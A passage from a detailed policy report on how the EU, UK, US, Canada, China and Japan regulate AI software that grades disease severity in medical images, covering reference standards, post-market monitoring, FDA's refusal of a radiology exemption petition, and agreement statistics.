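The same regulation kept medical devices under the Act's high-risk rules. The Act's first annex lists product laws in two sections. Products covered by Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly, whereas for Section B products the EU has to write equivalent requirements into the sector's own laws. The amendment moved only machinery to Section B, and its recitals still name the MDR among the laws in Section A. Articles from spring 2026 can mislead on this point because Parliament voted on 26 March to move medical devices as well, as Medical Device Network reported. Negotiators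 dropped that change in their deal of 7 May, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where makers can skip or reduce an AI Act duty because a product law already gives equal protection. The Act's accuracy duty looks like a candidate, since the MDR also requires accuracy. The duties on representative data and performance by group have no counterpart as close in the MDR, so makers would be unwise to expect relief from them.

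A further concession lets a maker that has sold at least one unit before August 2028 keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, the concession ends on 2 August 2030. The rule spares makers from re-certifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements. A company that knows its software reads too low in one artery might hesitate to retrain it if doing so makes the whole Act apply.

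The notified body will check the Act's AI requirements as part of the MDR assessment, so makers won't need a separate certifier. Existing notified bodies can check these requirements if the authorities have already assessed certain aspects of their competence, and they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

Technical standards are further behind. A maker that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. The others were still in development, so makers preparing for 2028 have no harmonised standard for measuring accuracy or checking data.

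The Commission proposed a separate reform of the MDR in December 2025, but it has not become law. It would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws, so the position of medical devices could change again. The Council had only produced a progress report by June 2026, when ministers passed the file to the incoming Irish presidency, according to Paquiry's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*. Parliament's health committee approved an amended version, RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. On 3 December, the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. Some of its members earn fees as notified bodies, so it has an interest in the outcome. For now, Rule 11 and the clinical evaluation duties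 are unchanged.

### The United Kingdom

Britain left the EU's legal system before the MDR took full effect, so its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on the EU's older directives. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces these regulations in England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland follows the MDR.

Like the directives, the 2002 Regulations require a measuring device to be sufficiently accurate, within limits the maker states. They were not written with AI in mind and do not specifically require subgroup testing. Their classification rules also leave much software in class I, where makers certify their own devices.

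In practice, European law gives British patients a good deal of protection, because Great Britain accepts devices with a CE mark under the MDR until 30 June 2030. The MHRA has proposed making that recognition indefinite. A company that sells the same coronary software in Paris and London will normally have prepared the full European clinical evaluation. This protection does not cover products made only for the British market.

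The UK government said in 2022 that it would classify software by risk, broadly as the IMDRF recommends, which would move many products out of class I. The MHRA has since started AI Airlock, a programme that tests real products with their makers to find gaps in its rules. In September 2025 it announced a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. These plans do not by themselves change the evidence a maker has to provide, but they suggest that the UK will rely on approvals from trusted foreign regulators and focus its own work on problems specific to AI.

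### Canada, China, Japan and the shared principles

The closest thing to a common position is a list of ten principles of good machine learning practice, which the IMDRF published in January 2025. The American, Canadian and British regulators had issued an earlier version in 2021. Under the principles, makers should keep training and test data separate, test on people who represent the intended patients, use reference standards that are fit for purpose, and assess how the doctor and the software perform together. The principles are not binding, and "fit for purpose" is too general to settle whether readings by three radiologists are an adequate reference standard for a knee.

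In its February 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices, Health Canada expects makers to explain how they chose and labelled their data and how they established the reference standard. It also says makers should consider differences such as sex and skin pigmentation throughout development, and should show how the device performs in the subgroups that matter for its use.

China comes closer to the American practice of writing rules for single types of product. Its device review centre published a general guideline on AI devices in 2022 and has issued others for particular uses, including software for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Under the general guideline, makers should document who annotated the images and how they resolved disagreements, and should test for repeatability, reproducibility, false negatives and false positives. New kinds of AI software that support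 medical decisions usually fall into class III, the highest. China approved DEEPVESSEL FFR, the coronary program that FDA cleared in 2022, as a class III device in January 2020.

Japan's regulator reviews new devices case by case, and an applicant with foreign data must explain why the results should hold for Japanese patients. This requirement makes sense for severity software because body size and patterns of disease differ between populations. Since late 2023, Japan has also offered makers of some software a two-stage approval, in which the first stage requires less clinical evidence and limits what the maker may claim.

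| | Reference standard | Agreement | Subgroups | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: MDR | Maker chooses and justifies it | Accurate enough for the purpose; maker states the limits | Maker defines the target patients | Evidence summary for class III and implants only |
| EU: AI Act, from August 2028 | None named | Maker declares accuracy and metrics | Representative data; results by group where appropriate | Instructions for users |
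| Great Britain | Maker chooses it | Accurate enough for the purpose; maker states the limits | No specific duty | Registration details, not evidence |
| Canada | Maker explains how it was established | Maker justifies its measures | Results for relevant groups | Clinical data for classes III and IV |
| China | Documented annotation by qualified people | Error rates, repeatability and reproducibility | Test data that cover the intended patients | Review reports for some products |
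| Japan | Settled in review | Settled in review | Foreign data must hold for Japanese patients | Review reports for new devices |
| IMDRF principles | Fit for purpose | Tests under clinically relevant conditions | Representative test data | Clear information for users |

Of the jurisdictions in the table, Canada makes the most information public. Once Health Canada has licensed a class III or IV device, the clinical information in the application generally stops being confidential, and anyone can ask for it. Some European makers sell the same products in Canada as in Europe, although they often say that their clinical data are too sensitive to publish.

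## The view that more evidence should come after marketing

Regulators in the United States and Europe ask for most of their evidence before a product goes on sale, and some developers think this is the wrong time. Before launch, a company usually tests its software on stored images that somebody selected, often for another purpose. CRESCOM's knee X-rays, for example, came from a research study that began recruiting in 2004. A hospital that buys the software wants to know how well it grades images of the hospital's current patients, taken on its own scanner. Tests on stored images can't fully show this.

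Hospitals also replace scanners and change how they take images, while makers keep improving their algorithms. If every significant change needs a new application, doctors must keep using the old version while FDA reviews the improved one. RSNA (2026), which opposes looser review, accepts part of this argument. It told FDA that many models have to stay "locked" after clearance, and that being unable to make controlled updates may itself put patients at risk.

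Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells software for reading chest X-rays and brain scans, argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that patients are also harmed when software never reaches them. It says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and that the country could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. An X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may wait hours for a reader. The company's nine FDA clearances cover 13 findings in total, but it wants American doctors to have systems that check for more than 100 at once.

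### What the trade associations asked for

FDA received 46 comments on its January 2025 draft guidance (Eglovitch, 2025, *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*). The two main American associations of device makers, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), wanted a thorough revision, and MDMA asked for a new draft with another round of comments.

Their main complaint was that FDA had written one set of recommendations for very different products. They wanted the guidance to cover only deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most recent image analysis. They thought FDA's existing software guidance was enough for simpler models, such as decision trees. They also objected that the guidance duplicated other FDA documents on labelling, cybersecurity, software validation and monitoring after sale. AdvaMed (2025) added in a letter to the White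 House science office that makers already have a legal duty to monitor and report on their devices in use.

The point about duplication is reasonable, but a simple model isn't necessarily low-risk. Errors in a short formula that estimates FFR are easier to trace than errors in a neural network, but either can lead a doctor to send a patient home with a dangerous narrowing.

The American College of Radiology (2025) complained that the draft encouraged makers to monitor their products after sale but did not require it. It suggested that FDA drop some premarket requirements, such as reader studies, in return for monitoring suited to the product's risk.

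### The petition to skip FDA review

Harrison.ai proposed a much larger change in October 2025, when it petitioned FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The law allows FDA to exempt a class II device if it can be confident of the device's safety and effectiveness without that review. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) sets out the petition's terms and the factors FDA considers, including whether users would notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone.

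The exemption would have covered software that finds or diagnoses abnormalities in radiology images, and software that moves urgent scans up the queue. A company with a clearance for one such product could have launched others without a 510(k). In return, it would have had to monitor them, train users and disclose more about how they worked. The special controls, including any requirement for a reader study, would still have applied, but FDA would not have seen the study results before the product went on sale.

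Coronary flow software and CRESCOM's knee software belong to other device types, so the petition did not cover them. But its arguments would apply equally to them, and if it had succeeded, their makers could have cited it as a precedent.

RSNA opposed the petition. It argued that radiology software can fail silently, by missing a finding rather than breaking down, that success with mammograms is weak evidence of success with lung nodules, and that monitoring after sale is too underdeveloped to replace review. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that the Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, was also strongly opposed. Three radiology societies had earlier urged the government to drop a similar exemption proposed by the outgoing health secretary, according to the American College of Radiology's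 *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021).

This time the American College of Radiology (2026) said that if FDA granted the petition, the agency should require a prior clearance in a closely related field, so that clearance of a product for flat chest X-rays would not count toward one that reads three-dimensional CT scans. The College also wanted makers to take part in an independent national registry. It gave its own registry, Assess-AI, as an example, so it stood to gain from this condition.

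The College also noted that products exempt from the 510(k) route would not have the summary that FDA publishes for each product it clears that way. The public learned from one such summary how often CRESCOM's software got grade 2 knees wrong. Without these summaries, American hospitals would be as poorly informed as European ones, so the College asked for a public substitute.

### FDA's refusal

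FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the 180-day deadline. If FDA had not answered by then, the law would have treated the petition as granted. FDA argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the law did not permit it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that, according to the letter, FDA had over several years put on hold every 510(k) application for one type of detection or diagnosis software. In each case the reasons included problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the applicants already had a clearance for similar software. FDA concluded that past success does not make a company's next product safe to exempt. Harrison.ai concluded instead that FDA should reconsider its expectations if nobody can meet them at the first attempt.

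The statistic fits both readings. FDA could help settle this by publishing what happened after the holds. If most makers had to correct their software or restrict its use, the reviews were finding real faults, but if most only had to rewrite their reports, that would support Harrison.ai's argument. The company has itself asked FDA to track how often makers remove findings from a product in response to reviewers.

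FDA had a stronger argument against the petition's claim that radiologists would readily detect harmful changes by looking at the images. It replied that nobody may know the patient's true condition until the software has already contributed to a wrong diagnosis. This applies especially to coronary software, because a CT scan doesn't show pressure. If an update raised every estimate by 0.03, the patient at 0.78 would move to 0.81, and no radiologist could tell from the scan.

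Harrison.ai has since endorsed other proposals from the public comments, including one to accept standalone tests instead of reader studies as the main evidence, because doctors routinely check the software's suggestions. The American College of Radiology made a similar argument about users who are qualified to read the images unaided. But the breast radiologists in Filippo Pesapane's experiment were also qualified, and still followed many of the planted errors. Monitoring could replace a reader study only if it recorded what doctors did when the software was wrong.

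Another proposal, to make more use of data from patients abroad, is easier to accept. FDA authorised HeartFlow's product based on a study done outside the United States. But data from routine use abroad can show the software's errors only where somebody has also recorded the true severity of the disease.

In February 2026, FDA proposed exempting some medium-risk devices from review, including blood pressure cuffs and porcelain teeth but no radiology software. It would exempt electronic stethoscopes only if they have no algorithms and no diagnostic output (FDA, 2026). AdvaMed (2026) responded by proposing many more devices, from dental cement to surgical masks. It proposed exempting hospital alarm systems only if they do not assign clinical meaning to a patient's data. Severity software could not meet that condition, because its purpose is to assign clinical meaning.

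### How a change control plan works

FDA suggested that makers pursue some of the petition's aims through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. Under the June 2026 rule for machine-learning software that takes measurements, a maker with such a plan still needs a 510(k) for the product itself, and FDA reviews the two together.

Under the text in the eCFR, the maker must document each planned change and how it will develop and test that change. The test results must meet the performance requirements in the plan. The maker must also assess the risks of each change and say how it will reduce them. The label must state that a plan exists, which changes the maker has made, what evidence supports them and how well the software now performs. The label must also include a version history and state how users will hear about updates.

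Suppose a company sells software that measures ejection fraction from ultrasound images. (The company, its plan and the figures are invented.) FDA has cleared the software for two scanner models, on which it typically differs from expert readers by 7.0 percentage points. The plan allows the company to add similar scanners. For each new model, the company must collect 150 patient studies from at least three hospitals and have experts measure them without seeing the software's results. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the typical difference must be below 9.0 points.

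A third scanner comes out, with sharper contrast. In the first test, the software traces the heart chamber too tightly and the typical difference is 9.8 points, so the company can't release the update. The company retrains the software on images from the new scanner, as the plan allows. It then collects 150 new studies for a second test, because it has learned from the failures on the first set and the rule requires test data that played no part in development. The typical difference is now 7.4 points, with an interval of roughly 6.6 to 8.3, and the software passes. With only 40 studies, the same difference would have had an upper limit of about 9.5, and the software would have failed.

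The company must also repeat its tests on the two older scanners, since retraining may have made the software worse on them. FDA's order in the Federal Register lists such a decline among the risks of planned changes, along with the risk that users misunderstand what has changed. If the software passes on the older scanners too, the company can release the update without a new 510(k). Measuring children's hearts would need a new application unless the plan already covered it.

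The fixed limit of 9.0 caps how much accuracy can be lost over successive updates. Without it, a plan that allowed each version to be half a point worse than the one before could let the typical difference grow from 7.0 to 10.0 in six updates without a single failure. The rule doesn't set the limits, so FDA's reviewers have to spot a plan that would let accuracy slip in this way.

Updates also complicate follow-up. If a hospital installs a new version between two of a patient's scans, the update may have caused any change in the result. The doctor could check by running the first scan through the new version. RSNA has asked for long-term access to old versions, which would also let the doctor run the second scan through the old one. It also wants FDA to make change control plans mandatory and to let hospitals, as well as makers, report unexpected results to the agency.

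Harrison.ai welcomes the plans but says they don't solve its main problem. A plan saves the company an application, but the company still has to test each change. Adding 100 findings to a chest X-ray product would require convincing evidence for all of them.

### What a hospital can see for itself

Once the software is in use, a hospital can easily monitor its outputs by counting how many patients fall at or below 0.80 each month and how many scans the software rejects. A sudden shift in either count is a useful warning. In 2023 Clarisse de Vries and colleagues reported two problems that a hospital could have caught by counting recalls. They had tested a commercial breast-screening program on three years of mammograms from one British region. At the preset threshold, the program would have recalled 48.3% of the women for further checks, while the service actually recalled 5.0%. Adjusting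 the threshold lowered the program's figure to 13.0%. The program's recall rate also roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines.

To measure the software's errors, a hospital needs a continuing supply of results from the reference standard, which routine care provides very unevenly. The software's outputs alone are not enough to judge its accuracy, because they may change when the patients change, and they can stay steady while accuracy falls.

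If 300 of 1,000 patients who had a coronary CT scan had significant disease, HeartFlow's software would flag 259 of them and miss 41, based on the per-patient rates in its main study. It would also flag 149 of the 700 patients without significant disease. If cardiologists then checked every flagged patient with a pressure wire, they would confirm disease in about 63% of them.

Suppose a new scanner makes the software miss 90 patients instead of 41. The hospital doesn't know about the extra misses because it sent those patients home without a wire measurement. It sees only that the share of flagged patients whose disease is confirmed has fallen from 63% to 58%. The same drop would occur if the software were working as well as before but the share of patients with significant disease had fallen from 30% to 26%.

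The hospital could look for missed disease by measuring a random sample of the patients it had cleared. In a sample of 100, it would expect to find about 7 with significant disease before the scanner changed and 14 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The measurement also requires putting a wire into the arteries, which would be hard to justify in people who seem well. Checking a knee grade is much easier, since specialists can re-read 100 X-rays without involving the patients. This is a problem for proposals to move evidence to after marketing, because the check is hardest to do for coronary software, where an error can leave a dangerous narrowing untreated.

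### Registries, recalls and complaints

Registries can partly fill the gap by following patients the software cleared. HeartFlow sponsored one called ADVANCE, with about 5,000 patients in routine care. Within a year, 0.2% of those with a software result above 0.80 had died of cardiovascular disease or had a heart attack, compared with 0.8% of the rest. This is reassuring about the patients the software cleared, but it doesn't show how far the software's values were from pressure-wire measurements, or how the same patients would have fared without the software.

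A registry like Assess-AI compares hospitals with a national benchmark, which can show that one site is doing unusually badly. An error that affects every site equally would also shift the benchmark, so no site would stand out.

Recalls show that some faults get past FDA's review. In 2025 Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues looked up 950 AI-enabled devices in FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that testing before marketing often missed faults that soon appeared in use. The other 890 devices may also have faults that nobody has noticed.

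FDA's adverse event database, MAUDE, is a weaker guide. Boris Babic and colleagues found 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of them about a handful of products. The American College of Radiology explains that radiologists rarely file such reports because, when they disagree with the software, they write the correct finding in the patient's report and move on to the next scan. FDA therefore never receives these disagreements, which might be useful evidence about the software.

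According to the College, American radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large hospitals may be able to absorb the cost, but small practices mostly have to trust the software's maker. If FDA asked for less evidence before marketing without changing how practices are paid, patients of small practices would have the least protection.

### Where US policy stands

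FDA's January 2025 guidance on AI-enabled devices was still a draft at the beginning of December 2026. Finalising it is one of the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, and Taylor reports that FDA took comments on those priorities until 30 November. The only new draft on the priority list concerns generative AI.

In 2025 FDA also invited comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, with topics including risk assessment, evaluation before marketing and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). Most severity software produces a number or a grade, so the paper has little direct bearing on it, but the paper might cover a program that drafted the whole radiology report.

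The final guidance may include more on monitoring, but makers won't be obliged to follow it. FDA already has a stronger tool in the special controls it can impose on class II devices, which by statute include post-market surveillance and patient registries. FDA could require makers of coronary software to keep comparing its results with pressure-wire measurements after launch, while still reviewing each new product before it goes on sale.

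## What should count as the true severity

Whether a company tests its software before or after launch, it has to compare the results with a reference standard, and supporters of the four views disagree about what that standard should be. The same software can look much better or worse depending on the standard the company chooses.

In its January 2025 draft, FDA says the standard should reflect the task the software performs and have support in current medical practice, which still leaves makers some choice.

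### Six kinds of reference standard

| Reference standard | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive measurement | The physical quantity in this patient | Severity in people too well to justify the procedure |
| Tissue sample | Damage that a scan shows only indirectly | The state of the rest of the organ |
| Central reading panel | What skilled readers conclude under one protocol | Errors that the readers share |
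| Routine clinical reports | What doctors concluded in ordinary practice | What careful graders would have concluded |
| Phantom of known size | Whether the software calculates correctly | How it copes with real patients |
| Later patient outcomes | Whether the grade is related to harm | Severity on the day of the scan |

The first four rows are ranked by how much a tester can learn from them about one patient's disease. An invasive measurement comes first because it captures the quantity itself. Tissue comes second because the sample is tiny and someone has to interpret it. In 2005 Vlad Ratziu and colleagues took two liver samples from each of 51 patients with fatty-liver disease during the same procedure. The two samples differed by at least one stage of scarring in 41% of the patients.

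A reading panel judges severity from the image alone, but its members follow a written protocol and don't know the software's answer. Routine reports come last because doctors write them in different ways and often know the patient's earlier results. They are plentiful and cheap to collect, so they are useful for finding gross errors.

Phantoms and later outcomes don't belong in this ranking. FDA considers phantoms useful for comparing algorithms, but they are too simple to show how software performs on a calcified artery in a beating heart.

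Later outcomes have a different weakness because treatment changes them. If software correctly reports a dangerous narrowing, the patient may get a stent and never have a heart attack. A researcher who looked only at heart attacks would count the correct result as a false alarm.

### What FDA wants to know about the standard

The 2025 draft would have makers tell FDA's reviewers:

- how they established the reference standard, and how uncertain it is
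- what they did about cases where the standard gave an equivocal result or none
- which grading protocol the clinicians followed, and what information they had about each patient
- how many clinicians took part, what their qualifications were and what the maker kept hidden from them
- how the maker collected their grades and settled disagreements
- how much the grades varied, both between clinicians and when one clinician graded the same case again, and whether that much variation is normal for the task

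The item about disagreements matters because the method of resolving them can change the final grade. Suppose three readers grade a retinal photograph as 1, 1 and 3. The majority vote and the median are both 1. If the readers discuss the case, the third may point out a small haemorrhage that the others overlooked, and they may all settle on 3.

In 2018, Jonathan Krause and colleagues at Google compared majority votes with the grades that retina specialists reached after discussing each case. Measured against those grades, a majority vote of ophthalmologists found only 83.8% of the eyes with moderate or worse disease. When the specialists' own majority vote differed from their final grade, the most common reason was that they had missed a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, an oversight that discussion corrected. But discussion also gives a persuasive colleague more influence, which is a good reason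 for readers to record independent grades first, as FDA recommends for people who annotate images.

### How well the pressure wire agrees with itself

The pressure wire is about as good a reference standard as severity software has, but its readings vary when the measurement is repeated. In 2013 Ricardo Petraco and colleagues analysed pairs of FFR measurements, taken ten minutes apart in an earlier trial, to see how often both would lead to the same treatment decision. They would do so more than 95% of the time when the first reading was below 0.75 or above 0.85, less than 80% of the time when it was between 0.77 and 0.83, and about 50% of the time when it was close to 0.80.

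In 2015, Nils Johnson and colleagues reported better repeatability when they used a fixed computer rule to choose the reading from each pressure trace. Across 190 pairs of measurements, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.018. If those differences follow a bell curve, a patient who measures 0.78 has about a 13% chance of measuring above 0.80 next time.

It would be convenient for makers of coronary software if the wire's variation explained most of the disagreement between the two methods, but it explains very little. When HeartFlow's software gave a result of 0.76 to 0.80, its differences from the wire had a standard deviation of 0.08. Suppose, less favourably than Johnson found, that the wire's repeat readings differ with a standard deviation of 0.03. The variance of a single reading is half the variance of the difference between two readings:

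- wire: 0.03² / 2 = 0.00045
- software compared with wire: 0.08² = 0.0064

The wire's random variation would then account for about 7% of the total, so a perfectly repeatable wire would reduce the 0.08 only to about 0.077.

Repeat readings can't reveal an error that affects both of them. If the wire's sensor has drifted by 3 millimetres of mercury and the pressure before the narrowing is 100, every reading of the pressure ratio is wrong by 0.03. Cardiologists can detect drift by pulling the sensor back to the tip of the catheter, where the two pressures should match. A maker that uses the wire as its standard should therefore report how many measurements passed that check and how repeatable they were.

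### Retinal photographs and the doctor in the clinic

For diabetic eye disease, the usual standard in research is a reading centre, where trained graders examine photographs from many hospitals under one protocol. Its grades can differ sharply from those of the patient's own doctor. Jennifer Lim and colleagues compared the two in a study of Eyenuk's retinal software, EyeArt, published in 2023. Ophthalmologists who examined patients through dilated pupils identified 27.7% of the eyes that the reading centre graded as having more than mild disease. Retina specialists identified 59.5% and general ophthalmologists 20.7%. The doctors rarely raised a false alarm, with a specificity of 99.6%. The software had a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 88.4%.

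Some of the doctors' misses may have been harmless. A few small haemorrhages can raise the grade under a reading centre's protocol, but a busy doctor may see no reason to record them.

If a maker used the doctors' grades as the standard instead, the software's measured specificity would fall from 88% to about 75%. This rough calculation assumes that the reading centre finds more than mild disease in 200 of 1,000 eyes, and that the software and the doctors make their mistakes independently. The doctors would miss about 145 of the 200. The software would correctly flag about 139 of those, and each would count as a false alarm.

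The US rule for retinal diagnostic software doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't specify a reference standard. The FDA created the device type in 2018 for a product then called IDx-DR. The rule requires makers to report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals, for each condition the software reports. They must also test under the expected conditions of use and measure how much the results vary with the user and the camera.

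The maker of IDx-DR chose a demanding standard. A reading centre at the University of Wisconsin graded wide, stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina, whereas the software received only two ordinary photographs of each eye. The graders could therefore see disease outside the software's images. Even so, they could not give a complete grade for 40 of the 892 patients who finished the tests. The software gave no result for another 33, which left 819 patients for the main analysis.

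### Fatty-liver biopsies and AIM-NASH

Readers disagree much more about liver biopsies. Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH) is a form of fatty-liver disease with inflammation and scarring. Companies testing drugs for it use biopsies to select patients and judge whether they have improved. Pathologists score fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, ballooning (the swelling of damaged liver cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4.

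PathAI's AIM-NASH proposes these scores for a pathologist to review. The European Medicines Agency accepted the tool for use in drug trials in its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), which includes the validation results. In that validation, the reference standard for each slide was the score two expert pathologists agreed on, with a third as tiebreaker.

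The last two columns of the table give weighted kappas from the main study of about 1,500 biopsies. On this scale, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and near misses count as partial agreement. The first column comes from a separate study of 607 samples.

| Feature | How often two pathologists gave the same score | Individual pathologists against the panel | Pathologists with AIM-NASH against the panel |
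|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 70.3% | 0.674 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 45.3% | 0.297 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 55.6% | 0.414 | 0.563 |
| Scarring | 61.5% | 0.645 | 0.653 |

With the software, agreement with the panel improved for inflammation and ballooning, the features pathologists disagree on most, and stayed about the same for fat and scarring.

EMA questioned whether this was the right comparison. In a drug trial, one pathologist using AIM-NASH would replace a whole panel, so outperforming individual pathologists was not enough. PathAI responded by combining the individual pathologists' scores into a second panel. That panel agreed with the reference panel slightly better than the AIM-NASH readings did, but the gap was within the margin of 0.1 that PathAI had set for its main comparison. Comparing the software with a second panel is more informative than comparing it with individuals, because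 the software can't realistically be expected to agree with the reference panel more than another good panel does.

EMA also asked how the results compared with published ones. Earlier studies had reported kappas for scarring from 0.48 to 0.84, so AIM-NASH's 0.653 could look good or poor depending on which studies PathAI cited. The agency eventually accepted that such comparisons are only a rough guide, since the studies used different patients and methods.

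Fewer than 4% of the slides lacked a final panel score. At EMA's request, PathAI repeated the analysis with best-case and worst-case values in place of the missing scores. The conclusion that AIM-NASH was no worse than individual pathologists mostly held, though the result for fat became borderline in the smaller study.

EMA's opinion, adopted in February 2025, covers one locked version of the software and one model of slide scanner. FDA (2025) qualified the tool on 8 December, almost six years after PathAI first met with the agency about it, according to the timeline the company gave EMA. FDA based its decision on the finding that AIM-NASH-assisted readings agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. Both agencies leave the final score to a pathologist, and both decisions apply only to drug trials.

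The pathologist has only limited control over the software's score. In the workflow that EMA describes, a pathologist accepts the score if it is within one point of their own and rejects it if the gap is two points or more. Pathologists differed from AIM-NASH by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%. A common goal in these trials is to improve scarring by one stage, so a pathologist can accept an error as large as the effect a company hopes to find.

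These errors are probably tolerable in drug trials. If they are equally common in the treated and placebo groups, they will usually hide part of a drug's effect rather than create a false one. In an early trial of the drug resmetirom, one pathologist found that 56% of treated patients had improved by at least two points on the combined activity score. The figure was 42% using a second pathologist's scores and 41% using AIM-NASH's, but all three sets of scores showed significantly more improvement with the drug than with a placebo. The comparison between groups would not protect a patient whose own treatment depended on the score.

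### Patients who never have the invasive test

A good reference standard can still mislead if only some patients receive it. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who had a coronary CT scan, HeartFlow's software flagged 259 of the 300 with significant disease and cleared 551 of the other 700. Suppose doctors send 90% of the flagged patients for a wire measurement, but only 10% of those the software cleared.

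Researchers who analysed only the measured patients would find 237 with significant disease, of whom the software flagged 233, so sensitivity would appear to be 98% when it is really 86%. They would find 189 without significant disease, of whom the software cleared 55, so specificity would appear to be 29% instead of 79%.

If the researchers know these referral rates, they can correct the figures by counting each measured patient from the cleared group ten times. That requires referral to have depended only on the software's result, and the corrected figures can still be very uncertain. In this example, the software would have missed disease in only four of the measured patients. If there had by chance been two such patients, the corrected sensitivity would be about 93%, and if there had been seven, it would be about 79%.

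HeartFlow avoided much of this problem by enrolling people already due for a catheter examination, but doctors had more reason to suspect disease in them than in the average patient who has a CT scan. The Dutch PACIFIC study came closer to solving it by taking wire measurements in 208 patients with suspected coronary disease, whatever their scans had shown. Few ethics committees would approve that for thousands of people, but a couple of hundred can be enough to reveal a serious distortion.

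### Software that learns its examiners' habits

A different error arises when the people who grade the test images also graded the training images, or learned to grade in the same way. Suppose a panel puts 20 of every 100 stage 2 livers in stage 3. Software trained on the panel's grades may learn to do the same. If the panel also grades the test images, those errors count as correct, and more accurate software would score worse.

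PathAI's validation carries some of this risk. Ten pathologists from its contractor network provided the scores used to train the model. The individual pathologists PathAI compared with the software came from the same network, and the company chose the members of the reference panels partly based on their earlier work for it. Even if nobody served in two roles, people who work for the same company may come to share its conventions.

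During training, PathAI's model estimated how far each of the ten pathologists tended to score high or low, and the finished software leaves those tendencies out. This can remove one pathologist's habit but not a habit that all ten share. EMA noted that all the validation data came from the United States and recommended including pathologists from other regions in any further work.

Ballooning shows how much the choice of panel could matter. In another part of the validation, three pathologists examined the same 160 small areas of tissue and reported ballooned cells in 44.4%, 57.5% and 69.4% of them. One pathologist counted a group of cells as ballooned that the other two and the software did not. A panel of pathologists who shared that view would have scored AIM-NASH lower.

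FDA's draft only partly addresses this problem. FDA wants makers to keep the test images away from developers and, in general, to collect them at different sites from the training images. But its list of information about the reference standard doesn't include whether the same people graded both sets. Makers could have a second panel, not involved in developing the software, grade a sample of the test images. They could then report how well the software agreed with each panel and how well the panels agreed with each other.

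### How to choose between standards

An invasive measurement should be the standard if trials have shown that patients do better when doctors act on it. The pressure wire meets this condition. Patients' later outcomes are still needed to show whether the software's errors do harm, as FAVOR III Europe did for QFR, but not to decide whether the software or the invasive measurement was right.

The best way to choose between two standards for ordinal grades is to look at the cases where they disagree and see which grade better predicted what happened to the patient. Reading centres already have some evidence of this kind. In a large American trial that began around 1980, about half of the eyes graded as having severe disease without fragile new vessels developed such vessels within a year. No comparable evidence supports the grades that doctors record in a busy clinic.

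Most of the 23 liver specialists who answered *The Asian Pacific Association of the Study of the Liver expert survey* called liver biopsy an imperfect standard, including for judging non-invasive tests. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* reports that continuous scores from PathAI's software, used instead of whole grades, predicted how long patients with stage 3 or stage 4 scarring survived without their disease progressing. That is encouraging, but a pathologist's scores might predict it too. Researchers could test this by taking stored biopsies that pathologists and the software scored differently and checking which scores better predicted how the patients fared.

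The outcome used to compare the software's grades with human readers' grades has to be independent of both. Knee replacement is not, because surgeons look at the X-ray before they decide to operate. The readers' grades might predict replacement better simply because surgeons see what readers see. Pain and walking speed a few years later would be a fairer test.

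## How agreement should be reported, and how close is close enough

After choosing a reference standard, a maker has to measure how closely the software matches it. The choice of statistic matters because the same results can look excellent by one and poor by another.

### Why correlation misleads

Papers on severity software often report a correlation coefficient first. It runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely software values plotted against reference values follow a straight line. It equals 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising line, even if the software and reference values differ. Software that reads every artery exactly 0.10 too low therefore has a perfect correlation with the pressure wire, yet it would report 0.85, which is healthy enough, as a worrying 0.75.

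Correlation also depends on how much the patients differ. Suppose the software has no bias and its random errors have a standard deviation of 0.08. If the wire values in a study have a standard deviation of 0.15, the correlation will be about 0.88. In a study of intermediate narrowings only, where the wire values might have a standard deviation of 0.07, the correlation will be about 0.66, although the software's errors are just as large. A maker can therefore raise the correlation by including many very healthy and very diseased arteries, which doctors had little doubt about.

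### Statistics for numbers

A better analysis starts from the difference, d, for each artery: the software's value minus the wire's. If s is the standard deviation of those differences, then:

bias = mean of d

limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × s

mean absolute error = mean of |d|

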